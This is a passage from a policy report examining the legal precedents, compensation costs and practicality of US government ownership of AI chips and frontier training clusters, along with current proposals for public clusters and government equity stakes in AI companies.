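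Price controls might help more. In 1950 the Court let the government pay only the official ceiling price for pepper it had requisitioned during the war, although the owner had been holding the pepper in the hope of a better price. If the government first rationed chips at a fixed price, as an allocation plan might require, it could argue that it owed only that price when it later took them. A court might be less sympathetic if the government had set the ceiling to make the seizure cheaper.

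### What a president could do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running them. Less than two months later, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman the authority to do this. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often relied on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

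A president who wanted to seize AI chips today would have even less legal authority to rely on than Truman had in 1952. The Defense Production Act then still contained a title on requisitioning property, though Truman's lawyers considered it too slow. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. The remaining parts let the president require companies to fill government orders first, but not take equipment that a company is using. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but that provision was written for factories and mines, and a court might not accept that a data center "produces" anything.

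Congress itself has much more freedom. It could take every AI chip in the country without paying the owners in advance, as long as they had a reliable way to get paid later. The main constitutional obstacle to a chip version of the 1946 Act is therefore the cost of compensating the owners.

### The bill for one cluster and for all of them

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In August 2026 it had the computing power of 1.11 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that it cost $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI installed the chips and servers in three stages between October 2025 and June 2026. If we again assume that they make up two-thirds of the cost and lose their value evenly over five years, they would still be worth about $21 billion.

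The market value is probably higher. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which is older and smaller. If resale values had risen as much as rents, the chips and servers at Colossus 2 would be worth $27 billion. If the government wanted the whole site, the building, cooling and power equipment would add about $12 billion.

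The national estimate starts from what buyers worldwide have paid for chips. They had spent about $304 billion by October 2025, based on Epoch AI's prices for chips alone. To reach a total of 50 million H100-equivalents, they would have bought about 32 million more since then. An H100-equivalent cost about $13,800 on average in 2025. The table uses $11,000 for the later purchases because chips have typically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

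| When bought | Price paid ($ billion) | Value left after five-year depreciation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 42 | 12 |
| 2024 | 108 | 57 |
| January–October 2025 | 154 | 108 |
| Since October 2025 (estimate) | 350 | 315 |
| World total | 654 | 492 |
| US share, at 75 percent | 490 | 370 |

So compensation for all the AI chips in US data centers might be about $370 billion. The figure would be about $300 billion if the world stock is 40 million H100-equivalents, and about $440 billion if it is 60 million. The assumed lifetime matters less because companies bought most of this hardware recently. Epoch AI thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years, which gives a range of $290 billion to $390 billion.

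A chip is of little use without its server and network. If those cost proportionally as much as they did at Colossus 2, the total rises to about $540 billion. Buildings and power equipment might bring it to $900 billion, slightly more than the Defense Department's annual budget. The government would own the equipment and could charge rent for it, so the net cost could be far lower. But the chips alone would lose nearly $100 billion in value in the first year, and the rent would have to cover that loss for taxpayers to break even.

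### Customers, lenders and foreign owners

Seizing a cluster would often hurt a company that uses it more than the company that owns it. OpenAI used data centers with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 but owned very little of the hardware. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2.

Customers who rent computing time might get no compensation if the government took the chips. In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that one company would produce in 1918, and the Omnia Commercial Company lost a contract to buy some of it below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia no compensation. A developer that rents computing time would probably be in the same position, unless its contract gave it something like a lease on particular machines. Congress could choose to compensate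 such customers, but that would make taking the chips more expensive.

Lenders have a better claim to compensation. Epoch AI reports that some companies have pledged their clusters as collateral and that outside investors own part of others through joint ventures. In Armstrong v. United States (1960), the Navy had taken unfinished boats from a shipbuilder that still owed its suppliers for materials. The suppliers had liens on the boats, and the Court ruled that the government had to compensate them for destroying those liens. A chip agency would therefore have to work out who had a claim on each cluster and divide the payment among the claimants. A lender could still lose money if the chips were worth less than the loan.

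If the government took only the chips, the companies would be left with half-empty data centers and the leases and electricity contracts they had signed to run them. Courts usually treat losses like these as a side effect of a taking and don't compensate owners for them.

Foreign companies are involved inside the United States as well. Epoch AI lists G42 as a user of Lake Mariner, a data center in New York State, and Japan's SoftBank as the owner of two sites planned for OpenAI. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1931 that foreign owners have the same right to compensation as Americans, in a suit by a Russian company over contracts for ships that the government had requisitioned during the First World War. A seizure could also convince foreign customers that American cloud companies were no longer safe suppliers, and no court would reimburse the companies for the lost business.

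The government could take ownership of chips without stopping the machines. The 1946 Act allowed former owners to keep custody of their material, and the government could likewise take title to a cluster and let the same engineers keep running the same jobs. This is a good answer to the claim that nationalization must cause chaos, but only as long as the government changes nothing, and presumably it would want the chips in order to change something. Even a short stoppage would be expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a 100-megawatt data center a year late costs its owner more than $500 million. At that rate, a year of idleness at a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $4.7 billion.

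A temporary takeover could also be expensive for the government. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the laundry's customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government should pay the owner for that loss as well as for the use of the plant. A cloud company that lost customers while the government held its chips could make the same argument.

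### A few owners and a few suppliers

People who favor public ownership can point out that private ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Five companies own most of the chips, and a large part of the stock is at fewer than a hundred sites. Congress would be negotiating with a few corporations, which is closer to the situation in 1946 than seizing cars or laptops would be.

This concentration makes a takeover much more practical, because the chips would be easier to find and count and there would be fewer owners who could sue. The government would still pay as much per chip, because Google is entitled to the same market value as a hospital. A takeover would also still affect the many customers who depend on each owner. The concentration is also incomplete, since Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for only about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI.

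Supply is more concentrated than ownership. Four American companies designed about 96 percent of the AI chips that companies had bought by October 2025, measured by computing power. Nvidia designed about 63 percent, Google 17 percent, Amazon 10 percent and AMD 6 percent, while Huawei designed the other 4 percent. If the government required the American companies to lease new chips instead of selling them, or to sell them only to a federal agency, it would not have to take chips from anyone who already owned them. The designers might still sue, but they would have a much weaker case than the owner of a seized cluster.

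### How soon new chips outweigh old ones

The best reply to the whole argument may be that existing chips will soon matter much less. If the stock doubles every T months and nobody retires any chips, the share that today's chips make up after t months is:

share = 2^(−t/T)

With a doubling time of ten months, the stock doubles three times in thirty months, so today's chips are then one-eighth of the total. Epoch AI's latest estimate is faster, with computing capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and doubling every seven months (range six to eight). Growth of two- to threefold in 2026 would mean a doubling time of about eight to twelve months. The table also includes a much slower case.

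| Doubling time | Today's chips as a share of compute after 12 months | After 30 months | Months until they are a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 5% | 23 |
| 10 months | 44% | 12.5% | 33 |
| 12 months | 50% | 18% | 40 |
| 24 months | 71% | 42% | 80 |

If growth continues at roughly its recent pace, a government that controlled only new chips would control most of the country's AI compute within about a year, and 80 to 95 percent after two and a half years. It would not owe the present owners compensation for a taking. The claim that it is too late to act is therefore mostly wrong for a government that is willing to wait.

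A single cluster's rank changes just as quickly. Colossus 1 became the largest AI data center in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the summer of 2026, Colossus 2 had eleven times as many.

The number of chips grows much more slowly than their total computing power. In the first three quarters of 2025, companies bought 2.8 times as much AI compute as in the same months of 2024, but only 29 percent more chips. If chip sales kept growing at that rate, the chips that existed in late 2025 would still be about 35 percent of all chips thirty months later. Nvidia's revenue has doubled since then, so the true figure is probably lower. A registry would need to track these older chips long after they had stopped contributing much to total computing power.

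Old chips also stay useful for longer than their age suggests. Anthropic was willing to spend billions of dollars in 2026 on a contract that included Colossus 1, parts of which were then nearly two years old. If only new chips came with federal restrictions, old ones would become more attractive and their owners would run them for longer.

More importantly, existing chips could still train powerful models even as their share of the total stock shrinks. Suppose one company kept 1 percent of today's stock, or 500,000 H100-equivalents. Using the earlier assumption of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about an hour and a half by mid-2029. Controlling only new chips is therefore a reasonable plan for a government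 that worries about whoever is furthest ahead, but it would do very little for one that fears a particular capability, because the chips needed are already in private hands.

This growth is not guaranteed. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest American owners were on course by the third quarter of 2026 to spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in, so they increasingly depend on outside money. Federal control could slow growth further. If private companies would have bought 30 million H100-equivalents in a year and a federal agency could afford only 10 million, today's private chips would remain important for much longer than the table suggests.

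Companies would also try to buy as much as they could before the rules took effect. If sales double every year, a year's delay between the announcement and the effective date would let them roughly double their exempt holdings even without stockpiling. Congress could prevent this by applying the law to every chip delivered after the bill was introduced, but some buyers would already have paid for those chips.

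## Proposals to own only the largest training clusters

The government would owe much less compensation and disturb far fewer customers if it took over only the clusters able to train the most capable AI models and left ordinary chips private. Congress drew a similar line in 1946, when it exempted research plants from government ownership if they were too slow to make enough material for a weapon in a reasonable time, but banned private ownership of anything larger. Most current proposals for public AI clusters include no such ban and would have the government build or acquire large clusters while private ones keep running.

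### A 1946 test for clusters

A law modeled on the 1946 exemption would need a substitute for the bomb and a deadline. Suppose the substitute is a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the usual American threshold, and the deadline is 90 days. If each H100-equivalent performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the limit is:

10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 321,500 H100-equivalents

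The answer depends heavily on both choices.

| Reference training run | Limit with a 30-day deadline | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 96,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 operations | 965,000 | 321,500 | 79,000 |

Every version of the limit would cover Colossus 2, which has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and exempt a university with 1,000. The 96 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks hold about 16 million H100-equivalents in total, so under the 90-day limit of 321,500 the government would own at most about 50 of them. The actual number would be smaller because a few sites are much larger than the rest.

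The law could give a federal agency ownership of any facility, or group of linked facilities under common control, that could perform 10^27 operations on one training run within 90 days. Unlike the 1946 exemption, this wording would protect small commercial clusters as well as research. Because the threshold depends on a cluster's capacity, an owner could not avoid federal ownership by promising to use the cluster only for answering customers' questions.

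Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed reference run would soon be out of date. Congress could instead set the limit at 1 percent of the country's AI compute, which is about 375,000 H100-equivalents today. That limit would keep covering whoever was furthest ahead, but it would not stop a dangerous capability from spreading to smaller clusters.

Owners could also shrink their clusters to avoid the law. A company with 400,000 H100-equivalents could sell a quarter of them before the law took effect, and the government would then own none of the company's chips. The law would in effect cap the size of private clusters, and the government would still have to pay for any frontier cluster it wanted. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 321,500 would cost roughly $10 billion. That is a large program, but Congress could afford it much more easily than the hundreds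 of billions needed to buy the whole stock.

### Splitting a training run between sites

The test assumes that frontier training needs a very large cluster. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data, then combine their corrections to the model's weights before the next step. They do this every few seconds, so the connections between them must be extremely fast. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though the models were small.

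In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The training data contained 1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/1,700 of a 10^26-operation run.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the public internet were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. That is a long extrapolation from a few small projects, and volunteers would have to find many more chips.

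Large companies can split a run much more easily because they own big sites and can connect them with dedicated fiber. In November 2025 Microsoft described linking its new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same job. Epoch AI has argued that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build larger single sites first.

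A size limit can still apply to clusters split this way if it counts linked sites together, as the November 2026 export rule does. Microsoft can't easily hide its data centers or the cables between them. Small sites would be harder to police. At the density of the largest AI data centers, a 10-megawatt site holds about 10,800 H100-equivalents, so 30 such sites would reach the limit, and each would look like an ordinary business data center. A company trying to hide such a network would still have to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers, which is a good reason to combine any size limit with a registry.

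### Running models instead of training them

Even a perfect limit on training would leave out much of what makes AI powerful. A developer that has trained a model can run copies of it at thousands of separate sites without fast connections between them, and can let each copy work longer on a problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on simulated computer networks. Letting a model process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau.

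In this test, a year and a half of model development improved results more than a tenfold increase in the computing used to run a model did. With 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company, while one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Whoever controls the training of new models would therefore still have a great deal of control over what AI can do.

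However, training has become easier to divide among separate sites. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Each site can generate attempts and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, this way in 2025 with computers around the world.

The final training run is also a fairly small part of a developer's work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development, mostly for experiments and models it did not release. If OpenAI had kept its smaller clusters and rented time on a federal one for final runs, most of its research could have continued in private. Public ownership would therefore disrupt developers less, but it would also give the government less control than the phrase "owning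 the frontier" implies.

A government could use a size limit to slow the leading private companies or make them train at a supervised site. To control what people do with a finished model, it would need rules on the model's weights and use that apply wherever the chips are.

### Four kinds of public cluster

Under the first kind of proposal, the state would own the cluster and a company would run it, as at Hanford and Oak Ridge. In the United States, the idea usually comes up as a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program in November 2024. It called for multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies but did not say who would own the chips. Congress has not adopted the plan. The Cairo Review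 also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as contingency planning.

Governments have gone further with public research compute. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, built with Nvidia and Oracle. That is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^27 operations in about four months, so a private cluster of the same size would pass the 90-day test. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund of public and private money for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Neither program restricts anyone else's cluster.

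*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states jointly run the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with a ban elsewhere on training above a set amount of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter. It would put clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities and ban training above 10^24 operations. Its cluster limit is about 20,000 times lower than the one calculated above because the agreement is meant to keep superintelligence from being built. The agreement would regulate where chips are kept and how they are used, which does not require a change of ownership.

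None of these proposals has been carried out, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging. In June 1946, weeks before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities potentially dangerous to world security. The Soviet Union rejected the American terms, and the authority was never created.

The most detailed recent proposal for a takeover applies only if AI companies fail. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the two companies may never be sustainably profitable, because models lose their value within months and competitors give away similar ones. (This is Nathan Sanders, not Senator Bernie Sanders.) Schneier and Sanders propose running the companies' research like a national laboratory and their computing like a water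 or electric utility, with local or regional ownership. Investors and executives would get no generous exit payouts, and salaries would follow civil service pay scales.

Waiting for a crash would make the takeover cheaper. But OpenAI rents most of its hardware, so a government that took it over would get its models, staff and rental contracts, and would have to deal separately with the companies that own the clusters. The failure hasn't happened yet, and Schneier and Sanders said its timing was unclear. By November, Anthropic had raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026), though a successful share sale doesn't prove that a company will be profitable.

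| Proposal | Owner | Size limit | Permitted use | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's AGI program | Not specified | None | Developing AGI | Federal contracts with companies |
| Solstice | Federal laboratory and private partners | None | Mainly science | New construction |
| European gigafactories | Public-private ventures | None | Research and industry | New construction |
| MAGIC | Member states jointly | Ban elsewhere above a training threshold | Developing advanced AI safely | Treaty and moratorium |
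| Schneier and Sanders | Federal agencies, with local or regional computing utilities | None | AI as a public service | Takeover after market failure |

Only MAGIC would ban private development above a set limit, as the 1946 Act did for large plants. The other proposals would add public capacity or wait for private capacity to fail.

### Government shares in AI companies

The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 concern government ownership of shares in AI companies. A shareholder has a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote for its directors, but no right to enter a data center, count the chips or stop a training run.

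President Trump confirmed on June 5 that his administration was considering stakes in the big AI developers and said the public could become "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the returns on to Americans. The government had already agreed to take shares in IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies in return for $2 billion in grants for quantum computing. But no legal mechanism existed for AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

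Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In an earlier op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal government representation on each company's board. Half the votes would let the government block most decisions, but it would need slightly more to impose one.

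This bill comes closer to controlling compute than the other share plans because it covers AI data centers and computing infrastructure as well as developers. It applies to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a cloud company would pass that threshold with about 7,600, far fewer than a frontier cluster needs. A company such as Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days, with no shared directors or officers. Ninety days seems very short for businesses that share buildings, networks and staff.

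The promised dividend would also be difficult to pay. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5 percent annual payment could give everyone more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. If private shareholders received the same dividend on their half, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year, nearly as much as the four biggest builders of data centers are investing in 2026. The fund could instead sell shares every year, but it would gradually lose its votes.

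OpenAI's reported offer is much smaller. In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested that each leading US developer give 5 percent of its equity to a national fund. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* values OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion, and notes that the plan would probably need Congress's approval and "stops well short of government control". According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other companies had indicated they would take part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

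The administration has not settled on a design either. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. Vice President JD Vance argued against annual cash payments and for "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

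By December 2026 the more concrete steps were private gifts. Bessent said in November that an Anthropic co-founder planned a large donation to Trump Accounts. According to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026), SpaceX and Elon Musk will give two shares to every active account. These gifts give children a small investment but don't give the government a vote. Sanders introduced his bill without cosponsors. It has not become law, and he will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January.

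### Who should be trusted with the largest clusters

Supporters of public clusters often argue first from security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories could not protect the weights of very powerful models from foreign spies, and that the government would eventually have to run the project. A single federal cluster could have armed guards, cleared staff and no ordinary customers. Forethought, a research organization, replied in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the effect on security is unclear, partly because a single national project would attract more determined attacks. Private companies can also build secure sites, and a government can require them to. The federal government would mainly need to own the cluster if companies could not afford the necessary security or refused to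 accept it.

A single owner would also make it clear who is responsible. The Cairo Review describes how officials temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 after a warning that its safeguards could be bypassed. The developer, its cloud provider, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision, and nobody had clear authority over the release. If the model had run only on federal machines, a federal agency could have decided. But Congress could also establish that authority by giving an agency power over releases, as it gave the AEC power over privately owned fuel after 1964.

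The argument about a fair return applies more naturally to shares. Sanders says the public deserves half of the companies because they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, answers that the Norwegian and Alaskan oil funds came from resources the state already owned or controlled. The difference is real for data centers that private investors paid for. His objection would not apply to a federal cluster built with public money, since taxpayers would own what they had bought.

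DeHaven also warns that the government could not stay neutral toward companies it partly owns while also buying from, taxing and investigating them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company. The stake would be worth $60 billion, and the government would gain if the company grew. A government that owned clusters would face a similar conflict. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and criticism of that combination was one reason Congress abolished it under the 1974 law and split the two jobs between separate agencies. A public cluster should have an outside regulator from the start.

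Critics expect public ownership to slow AI down. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition makes this choice better. He opposes government shareholdings as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes or general regulation. Schneier and Sanders reply that public laboratories have produced major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and that cooperation would save some of the money and energy companies spend on rival training runs. The AEC's record is mixed. It set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, but the government stayed with gaseous diffusion long after European producers had moved to centrifuges.

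Staffing is a more immediate problem. Schneier and Sanders want a federal AI laboratory to pay civil-service salaries, and they accept that some of its best researchers would leave, since many could earn far more elsewhere. The national laboratories they cite as a model mostly avoid civil-service pay limits, because contractors run nearly all of them and the scientists are not federal employees. A cluster needs fewer people than a laboratory, so the government could own the machines and let outside researchers use them. It would still need enough experts to tell whether an operator was following the rules.

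If federal ownership slowed American AI development, foreign rivals would not have to slow down too. The Center Square quotes critics of Sanders's bill who expect it to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The risk that clusters would move abroad is limited as long as Washington controls exports of the best chips, but Chinese developers would gain if a federal monopoly moved slowly. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing faces the same problem and has so far preferred to steer private laboratories, since researchers might leave a nationalized one. An international facility would remove much of this competition if China agreed to join and inspectors could find clusters outside it.

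The most serious objection is that a government with the only frontier cluster could become too powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse. Forethought's 2024 paper gives this concentration of power as the main reason to doubt that a single Western project would be a good idea. The government's 1946 monopoly on fissile material was less dangerous in this respect, because plutonium could not be used to run a ministry or monitor citizens.

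Supporters of public ownership have proposed safeguards against government abuse of very capable models, but these look weak. Schneier and Sanders rely on oversight by Congress. Sanders's commission would have seven members, but the same president might nominate most of them. Private ownership is also dangerous, because a few executives could abuse their control of the models, and voters can't remove them. But it leaves several organizations able to build competing systems and expose each other's misconduct.

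A government could keep this advantage by owning one or two frontier clusters, licensing private ones, and guaranteeing universities and independent testers time on the public machines. Courts and Congress would still have to limit how officials could use the public clusters. This would give up the single point of control that made the 1946 system attractive, and it would not stop private companies from racing each other. But the private clusters would still be available if the public project failed, slowed down or came under the control of people who would misuse it.
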